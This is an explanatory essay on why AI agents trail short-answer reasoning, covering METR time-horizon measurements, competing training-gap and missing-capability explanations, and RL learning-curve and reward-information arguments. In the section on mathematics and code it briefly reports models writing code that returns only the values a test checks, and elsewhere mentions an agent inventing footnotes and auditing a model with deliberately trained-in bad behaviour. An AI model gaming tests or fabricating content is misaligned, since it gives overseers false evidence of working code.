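# Why AI agents lag behind AI reasoning: too little training or missing capabilities

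## AI agents, short-answer models and the gap between them

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly takes an action and uses the result to choose the next one until a task is done. Companies use agents to fix software, operate websites and run experiments. The same models also do short-answer reasoning, which means solving self-contained problems, such as contest or exam questions, whose final answers a marker can check immediately.

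AI models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, but they still fail many of the paid freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

There are two main explanations for the gap. The training-gap explanation is that agents fall short mainly because models have had too little training on agentic tasks, so more of it should soon close most of the gap. The missing-capability explanation is that models lack the ability to get better at a job by doing it, keep memories from one session to the next, or keep an accurate record of a situation as it changes. On this view, neither more of the current kind of training nor better short-answer reasoning will provide these abilities.

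### A contest problem and a software fault

School mathematics contests include questions such as "What are the last two digits of 7 to the power 2026?" The last two digits of successive powers of 7 are 07, 49, 43 and 01, and then they repeat. Since 2026 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, the answer is 49. The question contains everything the solver needs, and nothing changes while the solver thinks. A solver who makes a false start loses only the time it takes to go back, and a program can mark the answer by comparing two numbers.

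A customer complains that an online shop charges the wrong total when an order has two discount codes. An agent is asked to fix the fault in the shop's code repository, the collection of files that make up its software, which the agent has never seen. It lists the files, searches them for the word "discount" and opens the few that match. It then runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether each part of the software works as it should. They all pass, so no test covers the fault. The agent writes a new test that reproduces the complaint, finds the line that applies the second discount to the original price, and changes it. The new test passes, but an older test for refunds now fails because the refund code relied on the old calculation. The agent has to decide whether to repair the refund code or undo its own change, and it can decide well only if it has kept track of what it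 changed and why.

Most of what the agent needed was not in the complaint, and each action changed the situation in which it took the next one. Both features become more pronounced as jobs get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time.

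### How a model learns, and what stays fixed afterwards

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the correct fragments a little more likely. Through pretraining, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of ordinary reasoning.

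Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the weights towards those that scored well. For the contest problem above, the program only has to check whether the final answer is 49. If five out of sixteen rollouts end in 49, the reasoning in those five becomes more likely in future, without anyone having to write out a worked solution.

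The same method works for agents, but developers must also build an environment, which is a simulated workplace such as a code repository or website, with tasks and an automatic way to score them. For the discount fault, the environment would contain a copy of the shop's software, the customer's complaint, and hidden tests that pass only when both totals and refunds are correct. A rollout may run to hundreds of actions with a single score at the end. RL has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers find RL harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a new research direction.

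A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. In use, the model can take into account only what is in its context window, the text available to it at one time: its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its actions and its own earlier reasoning. It can use that text to improve within a session, which researchers call in-context learning. This doesn't change the weights, so an agent that spends Monday learning its way around the shop's repository has the same weights on Tuesday.

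Anything that carries over has to be stored elsewhere, usually in the scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and stores its notes. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and puts the output into the context window. When the window fills up, the scaffold may cut or summarise older material. An agent's score therefore always reflects both the model and the scaffold, and the choice of scaffold affects results enough that METR tries out several on a small practice set before it measures a new model.

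### The time horizon

Researchers need a common scale to compare progress on contest problems with progress on repository bugs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the time a skilled human takes to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's staff first pay professionals to do each task against the clock. An agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Finally METR fits a curve for the chance of success as task length grows. METR (2026), in a March post on the assumptions behind these results, gives the curve in a form equivalent to this one:

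$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Suppose *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.87, so that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The agent then succeeds at about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. On the same curve, its horizon for 80% success is only about 24 minutes.

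Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's figures, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

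The formula also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is only roughly true. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

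### METR's comparison across domains in 2025

Kwa and colleagues had measured horizons almost entirely on software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether horizons followed the same course in other kinds of work. It estimated them from many models' public scores on nine existing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), without running new experiments.

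When a benchmark's results were broken down by task or difficulty, METR could fit both *h* and *β*. Often it had only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both, so it set *β* to the average slope from its own software suite (about 0.6 on a scale that counts length in doublings, equivalent to the 0.87 in the example above). It then found the *h* at which the curve, averaged over the human times of all the benchmark's tasks, matched the model's actual score. METR checked this method on its own suite, where it already had estimates from the full results. The new estimates were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two.

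Contest mathematics, science questions and coding had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Visual computer use, in which an agent operates a desktop or a website much as a person would, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, or a minute or two. It was improving at a similar rate but was about two years behind. Self-driving improved more slowly, with the distance Tesla's system covered between human interventions taking about 20 months to double.

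In these figures, the gap between thinking and acting depends on the kind of agentic work. METR's software tasks are agentic, with a model in a scaffold using tools over many steps, yet in 2025 they fell in the same group as contest mathematics, leaving no gap to explain. Desktop computer use lagged by nearly two orders of magnitude.

Even the large gap may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks. The main benchmark for visual computer use was OSWorld, which sets everyday tasks on a desktop computer. METR noted that the OSWorld paper had traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate clicks. The paper itself reports that more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures contained such errors, and that agents often wrote out a sound plan and then missed the button. Some of these failures may have had other causes too, so the figure is an upper limit on what better clicking alone would have fixed. METR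 also doubted that clicks could explain the equally poor results on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks where agents can read the page as text. Still, missing a button is a problem with sight and aim, so the score of an agent that cannot hit one reveals little about whether it could remember or learn.

Many of the human times in the comparison were also guesses. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the time for contest mathematics questions from the length of the exam, which allows 180 minutes for 15 questions. For programming problems, Kwa used 8, 20 or 40 minutes depending on difficulty, based on how long similar problems had taken during preparation for job interviews. For another mathematics benchmark, Kwa attempted 28 problems with a timer and got 24 right. For OSWorld, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations and adjusted it because people succeed at only 72% of the tasks. Errors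 in these estimates could easily change the order of mathematics, science and coding, but they are much less likely to account for a factor of 40 to 100.

### What later measurements changed

Software horizons have since grown quickly, and the estimates have become less exact. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. Soon afterwards, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its suite could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week,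 according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

The missing human baselines matter more at these lengths, because the longest tasks are the least likely to have been timed on people. METR reckons that when its staff had to estimate a task's length, four in five of their estimates fell within a factor of four of the true value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this kind of uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates of how fast models are improving at software tasks are therefore more reliable than any estimate of how long a task a given model can do.

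Most of the later evidence for mathematics is not measured in time horizons. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a benchmark of research-level problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and in the hardest cases days. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that the best score on FrontierMath by about the spring of 2026 was 50%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. That number is only a rough marker, because models have since scored higher and Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June. Loosely interpreted, a 50% score on problems that take several hours would put mathematics in the same range as software at that time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* cites a newer time horizon for mathematics of 30 minutes, from the UK's AI Security Institute, but that figure is for a model that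 must answer without writing out any reasoning, so it is not comparable with METR's figures from 2025.

Some models are relatively stronger at software than at mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* included a comparison from May 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models did better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their general ability would predict. The software advantage had held across most generations, including recent ones. The mathematics shortfall may have been narrowing, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 it was within one point on Epoch AI's index. Developers evidently have some choice about which of the two to prioritize.

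So in the later figures, mathematics and software both rose from an hour or two to many hours, with no clear gap between them. The gap is clearer between tasks that a program can grade and other work. METR's software tasks are self-contained and have exact success criteria. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that anything a program can grade can also serve as an RL environment, so developers can train on work very like the test. In earlier experiments, METR had found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

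Data from ordinary work also suggest a gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the institute's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models averaged 65%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compared METR-style estimates of the length of task AI can complete with the lengths OpenAI and Google report for AI in their own offices. At 80% reliability, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the METR-style figures from a general index of ability because METR had not measured those models directly, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. Still, a gap of roughly that size would be close to the one METR found in 2025 between coding and using a mouse, and this one is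 within technical work, where agents have had the most practice.

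## What each explanation claims and what would tell them apart

Either explanation can account for why agents do better on work a program can grade than on ordinary office work. Developers may have built training environments mainly for gradable work, so agents have practised little else. Or office work may depend more on remembering and learning, which gradable tasks seldom require.

In 2025, the two sides predicted very different results if developers kept collecting data but found no new methods. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that RL could now bring language models to expert reliability, given the right feedback. His colleague Trenton Bricken added that data on white-collar tasks is so valuable and easy to collect that those tasks should be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, disagreed in a June essay for the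 Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He wrote that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled, because models do not get better at a job over time as an employee does, and more data would not change that.

Patel still holds that view of current models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) writes that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". This view is compatible with a forecast of fast progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI will soon do AI research. The missing-capability explanation is a claim about what can be achieved with the present kind of training, in which models are trained by RL on separate tasks in simulated environments and their weights then stay fixed.

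### A learning curve with a ceiling

Suppose a developer keeps testing an agent on the same set of tasks as its training goes on. A simple model of the results is

$$S(x) = C - (C - S_0)\,e^{-x/k}$$

Here *S(x)* is the success rate after *x* units of agentic training, *S₀* is the rate at the start, and *C* is the ceiling that the rate approaches as training continues. Every *k* units of training close about 63% of the remaining gap to *C*, so a larger *k* means slower improvement. A unit could be a thousand environments or a million rollouts.

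If the training-gap explanation is right, *C* is close to the success rate of skilled people on the same tasks, and agents are still far to the left on the curve. If the missing-capability explanation is right, *C* is well below that rate on any task that needs the missing ability.

In an illustrative example, two agents both start at 10%. One has a ceiling of 95% and a *k* of 1.7, and the other has a ceiling of 60% and a *k* of 1. At *x* = 0.2, both succeed about 19% of the time. At *x* = 3, the first succeeds about 80% of the time and the second about 58%.

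The curves start out together because both initially rise at a rate of (*C* − *S₀*)/*k*, which is 0.5 in each case. A high ceiling approached slowly can have the same initial rate as a low one approached quickly, so rapid early progress cannot settle the dispute. At *x* = 1 the scores are 48% and 42%, and a test of 100 tasks, with a standard error of about 5 points, could easily miss that difference. The difference in ceilings shows up later, in how fast the gains shrink. The first agent gains 38 points between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and 21 between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, while the second gains 32 and then 12.

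Real training runs have the same problem. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems and another on both mathematics and coding. They fitted two curves to the scores from the first 200 steps, one with a ceiling and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of computing power. The two curves often fitted these early scores almost equally well, so the quality of the fit could not show which curve each run would follow. When the researchers continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power, the mathematics run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, but the mixed run began to level off. Even a run that shows no ceiling so far must eventually level off, because no success rate can pass 100%.

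With a long enough run, a developer can estimate the ceiling before reaching it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve instead of the exponential one above:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (m/c)^b}$$

In this version *R* is the success rate, *R₀* its starting value, *A* the ceiling and *c* the computing power used. The model has made half its total gain when *c* equals *m*, and *b* sets the steepness. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of processor time in one run, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 hours. They also found that some training methods that looked better with little computing power ended up with lower scores when given much more. Both groups worked mainly with short-answer problems that a program can check. A long agentic task produces far fewer scores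 for the same amount of computing power, so its ceiling should be harder to estimate.

Both explanations also need to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Defenders of the training-gap explanation can answer any disappointing score by asking for more training, so they should say roughly how much training, on how many kinds of environment, should bring agents near human level. Defenders of the missing-capability explanation can look at whatever agents fail at and declare the relevant ability missing, unless they name the ability and the tasks that depend on it beforehand. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* does at least list six problems, including continual learning, hierarchical planning and reliability, and asserts that language models have made no progress on any of them. This is hard to accept for reliability, since agents now usually succeed at software tasks of a length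 at which they usually failed in 2025.

### Five tests

The explanations differ on more than the ceiling. The table shows what each one predicts for five kinds of experiment.

| Test | Training-gap explanation | Missing-capability explanation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) More training on the same kind of task | Success keeps rising until it is close to that of skilled people. | Success levels off well short of skilled people on tasks that need the absent ability. |
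| (b) Transfer to unfamiliar environments | Agents do better in new environments as developers train them on more varied ones. | Gains carry over to similar environments and mostly disappear where the agent has to learn something new. |
| (c) Giving the agent external notes | Notes help more as agents practise keeping them, and in time they are memory enough. | Notes help with facts but much less with skills, and practice at keeping them leaves a large shortfall. |
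| (d) Longer tasks | Success falls because there are more chances to slip, and the fall becomes gentler with training. | Success falls more steeply where later steps depend on earlier ones, and training changes this little. |
| (e) Repeated related tasks | After enough varied training, agents improve over the first few tasks in a new job. | The tenth task goes little better than the first, however much training came before. |

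Almost every entry in the table describes a change as training increases. A single measurement of today's agents can't tell the two explanations apart, however poor the result, because both predict poor performance. Telling them apart requires comparing versions of an agent that have had different amounts of training.

The boldest prediction of the training-gap explanation is about transfer. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) grant that models trained in a few narrow environments cope badly outside them, but they expect training in thousands of diverse environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Poor transfer after narrow training is therefore not evidence against their view. Transfer also varies between models. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved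 at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. An experiment on transfer therefore needs several models and a range of training sets to be informative.

Failures with notes are harder to interpret because they have two possible causes. Patel compares giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and handing the next pupil a page of advice. If that comparison holds, even excellent notes will not teach a skill. But an agent may also do badly because it writes poor notes, which practice could correct. A researcher can test for this by giving the agent notes written by a competent person. If the agent then does well, the problem was the quality of its own notes.

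Nobody disputes that agents succeed less often on longer tasks. A useful test would compare two sets of tasks with equally many steps of equal difficulty, one in which each step stands alone and one in which each step depends on what happened earlier. A much larger drop in success in the second set would point to memory or state tracking. If further training then removed the difference, that would show that present methods can produce the ability.

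*Continual Learning Bench* directly tests whether systems improve over repeated tasks. It covers six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and strategic games. The tasks within each field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent, which a system can discover only if it keeps information from one task to the next. The benchmark also measures gain, which is meant to separate what a system learned during the tasks from what it could already do, because otherwise a strong model that learns nothing could outscore a weaker one that learns a great deal.

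### Positions between the two

**The ability exists but is weak.** *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* treats continual learning as a spectrum and considers it an early form when coding agents save lessons in files for later use. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, also sees the deficits as a matter of degree. In the learning curve, a weak ability could appear as a high ceiling with a large *k*. An agent with a 95% ceiling and a *k* of 10 would reach only 32% at *x* = 3, compared with 58% for the agent with a 60% ceiling, and would not overtake it until *x* was about 9. A developer limited to three units of training would see no practical difference between a weak ability and a missing one.

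Repeated sampling can help to distinguish them. Cheng and colleagues tested a Qwen model on a set of puzzles called BoxNet. Before RL, it succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts but solved 34% of the puzzles at least once when given 1,024 attempts. RL on mathematics raised these figures to 9.9% and 51%. The model could evidently do more before RL than its single-attempt score suggested, and RL made some rare successes common. On other benchmarks, especially in mathematics, RL raised the single-attempt score but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. Repeated sampling cannot prove that an ability is absent, because a model that fails all 1,024 attempts might still succeed very rarely.

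**The ability is absent but trainable.** In this case, the curve flattens out under present methods, and a different kind of training, aimed at memory or learning itself, would produce a new curve with a higher ceiling. Ceilings depend on the training method. Khatri and colleagues raised one from 0.52 to 0.61 by making the calculations in the model's final layer more precise, without changing the data or the model's design. A plateau therefore reflects both the model and its training method, so a proponent of the missing-capability explanation has to show that the plateau persists when developers change the details of the training.

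**Different tasks fail for different reasons.** Suppose agents level off at 61% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. They might have a 61% chance on every task, or they might succeed 95% of the time on 60 tasks and 10% of the time on the other 40. In the second case, the training-gap explanation is right about most of the benchmark and the missing-capability explanation may be right about the rest. METR's results for GPT-5, which always passed some tasks of a given length and always failed others, look more like the second case. Greenblatt takes a similar position on jobs. In 2025, Greenblatt thought that something other than learning on the job was limiting agents on most useful tasks, and that in software they were usually just confused or bad at acting. Greenblatt accepted that learning might be the limit for the podcast editing that Patel had tried to hand over. The view that the reason varies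 by task seems the most plausible of the three positions, and it means that researchers should report ceilings for groups of tasks instead of a single average.

### Explanations that belong to neither side

Some failures have little to do with what a model has practised or can learn. Poor tools are one cause, as with the inaccurate mouse clicks that METR noted in 2025. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member asked agents to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not select and copy all the text at once, so it copied the text block by block. Better software might fix that. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, transferred the main text but added invented footnotes, which is harder to blame on the tools.

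In a separate essay, Epoch AI asks why so many ten-minute tasks remain unautomated when, by METR's measure at the time, agents could do tasks that take about an hour. One reason is that a time horizon applies only to the kind of work it was measured on. Measured on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. Employers also need agents to succeed much more than half the time. By naively extending METR's curve, Epoch AI estimates that an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than one minute at 99%.

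The rest of the answer concerns how jobs fit together, which the essay illustrates with email. Models write good emails quickly, yet the essay's writer still had to answer a message about a possible job, because a model had no information about whether the writer wanted the job or was free. It also could not follow up on a conversation it had no record of. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but giving it access to conversations would mean recording much of people's working lives, which creates privacy and security problems. The essay also rejects the idea that automating every one-second task would automate the whole economy, because when a long job is cut into tiny pieces, each piece depends on context from the others and it is hard to tell which one caused a failure.

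Slow adoption is another possible explanation, since firms may take years to reorganise around a tool that already works. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel dismisses this as an excuse for missing capabilities. Slow adoption may well explain low use of AI across the economy, but it cannot explain failures in a trial like Epoch AI's, where the staff member spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each task.

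To test for causes of this sort, a researcher can change the tools or the information without changing the model's weights. If success jumps, the model already had the ability. The test is less conclusive for missing context, because a capable worker can gather context. New employees also start out knowing nothing about their employer's preferences, and they learn them by asking, reading and watching how colleagues react. When Epoch AI's staff member gave Claude about forty comments on a draft article, Claude fixed some problems and introduced others, and the writer preferred to start again. Missing context could explain the errors in the first draft, but by the third Claude had been told a good deal about what the writer wanted, so the remaining errors need another explanation.

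## The argument that agents have had too little training

Most of the text on the internet is finished work, so a model trained on it gets many examples of the results of office work but very few of how people did it. A public code repository contains the corrected program and perhaps a line about the fix, but not which files the programmer opened, which guesses turned out wrong, or why they repaired the refund code instead of undoing the change. A spreadsheet posted online has no record of the clicks that produced it.

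The training-gap explanation starts from this shortage. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) compare it to training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, on only the text available in 1980. There would have been far too little text, however much computing power the developer had. They thought developers trying to automate software engineering in 2025 were in the same position, with plenty of computing power but too few examples of the job. All three work at Mechanize, a startup that sells training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

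### Why mathematics and code came first

RL can supply the practice that the internet lacks, but only where something can score the model's attempts. In the interview *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas told Patel that this was largely why models improved at some kinds of work before others. Earlier RL relied on people choosing the better of two answers, and people tend to favour longer answers. Checkable answers and software tests avoid that bias, though models sometimes work out which values will pass a test and write code that returns only those. Douglas still thought tests reliable enough that AI would probably help win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, since more of the steps towards a scientific discovery can be checked.

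These tasks are also easy to produce. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for Epoch AI, found that mathematics and coding tasks came first and were still the most plentiful. Most mathematics problems need only a question and an answer, with no environment. For code, a developer can copy a repository as many times as needed and start a rollout in each copy.

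Douglas gave two more reasons, both about the labs' priorities. Coding was so valuable that it made sense to put people on it first. Researchers also liked working on tests they found impressive, so they cared more about a model that could beat them at contest mathematics than about one that could build a better spreadsheet. Douglas thought one person-month would be enough to get an agent to search someone's email and click through tax software. If so, much of the gap comes from what the labs chose to work on. Outsiders can't easily check this, though, and people could excuse almost any failure by saying that nobody has tried to fix it yet.

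### Ten thousand years of practice

Erdil and colleagues propose training in two stages. The model first learns to imitate records of professionals doing the job, so that at least some of its later attempts succeed. It then practises through RL in environments that reproduce more of the job's complexity. Erdil and colleagues considered the environments of 2025 rudimentary. Learning in one was like learning software engineering with no internet access, office tools that lacked basic functions such as search, and no way to work with more than two people at once.

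Barnett and colleagues estimated how much practice a model would need. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years without a break. Writing the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take a person tens of thousands of years. R1's RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Using as much computation for RL as developers then used to pretrain the largest models would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times more. If practice grows in proportion, a model would need about 6,000 years of it. Barnett and colleagues settled on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, since nobody knows how often future models will repeat each task.

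Barnett and colleagues expected much of this practice to come from a method they call replication training. The agent receives a detailed specification and must write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, and a grader compares the two. The internet has plenty of software to copy. Rebuilding a 10,000-line encryption tool would require an agent to follow instructions precisely, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep working on a job that might take a person months. They admit that good tests take a lot of engineering and that programmers seldom copy existing software exactly. They also doubt that replication training would make agents competent at management, or at planning outside software.

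If they spread the cost over several years, the largest developers could afford Mechanize's target of 10,000 years of practice, at least near the low end of the estimated cost. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. If an average task takes a person eight hours, the target is about 11 million tasks, which would cost between $2 billion and $22 billion. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Longer tasks would reduce the number needed but cost more each, and complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000.

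Generating tasks automatically would be cheaper, but Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) warn in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that making more tasks on a fixed budget makes them less varied and less informative. Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task, so a useless $200 task wastes twelve times its price in computing. The point is sound, but Mechanize sells carefully made tasks and has a commercial interest in arguing this.

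Erdil and colleagues accept that present learning algorithms are much less efficient than the human brain, but they call poor transfer "a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They expect sufficiently varied practice to give models the ability to learn from their own successes and failures in real jobs, as well as a long list of skills. They agree with their opponents that agents lack this important ability, but disagree about whether present methods can produce it.

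Douglas made a similar prediction by comparing RL to the history of language models. Around the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, developers got the best results by training a model separately for each use. GPT-4, with much broader training, generally did better than smaller specialised models. Douglas saw early signs of the same change in a version of Claude that could investigate another model and find the bad behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into it. Nobody had used RL to teach Claude that job, but the job combined coding, science and language, which Claude had practised. The example is therefore stronger evidence that a model can combine familiar skills than that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of work.

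### How much a pass or a fail can teach

Even with plenty of environments, agents may learn slowly because long attempts produce so few scores. Information theory gives a limit. If an agent passes a task with probability *p*, then finding out whether it passed provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. At *p* = 0.5 the result is worth one bit, the most a pass or a fail can provide. At *p* = 0.01 it is worth about 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain anyway. The same is true at *p* = 0.99, so an agent that already succeeds at nearly every attempt also learns little from each new one. That matters for employers who need very reliable agents.

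The compute an attempt needs depends mainly on the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 5,000 tokens per attempt and a long agentic task takes 500,000. If the model succeeds half the time at both, the mathematics problem provides 200 bits of information per million tokens and the agentic task provides two. If it succeeds at the agentic task only 1% of the time, that task provides about 0.16 bits per million tokens, roughly 1,200 times less than the mathematics problem.

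In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that pretraining provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token of text early in pretraining, and about 3 bits once it predicts text well. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that an agent might write a million tokens before it received a single pass or fail. That is on the order of a million times less information per token than in pretraining.

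In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel adds that RL works worst on the tasks a model is weakest at. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1%. Pretraining uses the correct word itself, which provides 6.6 bits of information. RL uses only whether the word the model produced was right, which provides 0.08 bits on average. Learning is also erratic at low success rates, because most batches of attempts contain no success and an occasional lucky attempt changes the weights sharply. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a batch of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one. At 2%, that chance rises to 73%. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model already succeeded at least 2% or 3% of the time.

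As Ord notes, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty online comment matters little, while knowing whether an approach worked is nearly always useful. Even a small amount of information can change a model a great deal. If a model made 64 attempts at each of R1's 600,000 problems, the results would hold at most about 38 million bits, or less than five megabytes. Yet this sort of training has made models excellent at mathematics, presumably because pretraining had already given them most of the knowledge they needed. If *x* in the learning curve measures computing power, long attempts mean a larger *k*, but they do not in themselves imply a lower ceiling.

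Ord's best guess is that RL makes a model much better at a narrow task but less general. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, once hoped that its Atari-playing system could apply what it learned in one game to others, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning another. If RL affects language models the same way, Mechanize's customers will get agents that are good at what they practised and not much else.

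Ord has also argued, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that RL gives poor returns in general. Using OpenAI's published benchmark results, he found that matching the gain from giving a reasoning model 100 times more computing power when it runs typically took 10,000 times more in RL training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The first point is a reasonable objection to the exact ratio, since so few training runs have been published.

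### Getting more from each attempt

Developers can give partial credit. For the discount fault in the online shop, a grader might award one point each for correct totals, correct refunds, passing all the older tests and leaving other files alone. The five possible scores can provide at most 2.3 bits instead of one. But information grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible scores, so a finer final score cannot make up for an attempt that is 100 times longer. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits even from a very fine score.

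Scoring intermediate steps has more potential. A grader that made 100 separate checks during the 500,000-token attempt could in principle provide as much information per token as the mathematics problem. In practice the checks would overlap, since an agent that fails one will often fail the next. They are also expensive if people have to write them. Douglas described a trade-off between paying people to break tasks into graded steps and paying for the computing power to let a model keep trying until it succeeds. He said that in 2025 companies spent more on computing. A model can do the grading instead, but Patel points out that DeepSeek's R1 paper reported difficulty making such graders useful. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) describes a project in which a model graded coding attempts without running the code, and its grades depended more on the agent's style of reasoning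 than on the fix itself.

Models can also generate tasks of suitable difficulty. In one method that Zhang describes, a program introduces faults into a working repository until a test that used to pass fails. The agent is given the broken repository as its task and graded by that test. Another system rewards the task-writing model for producing tasks that the agent solves about half the time, because results are most informative at that rate. This keeps *p* near 0.5 but doesn't shorten the attempts. Generating tasks is also wasteful. One project discarded about half of the tasks that had survived earlier checks, because a leading model failed all 16 of its attempts at them.

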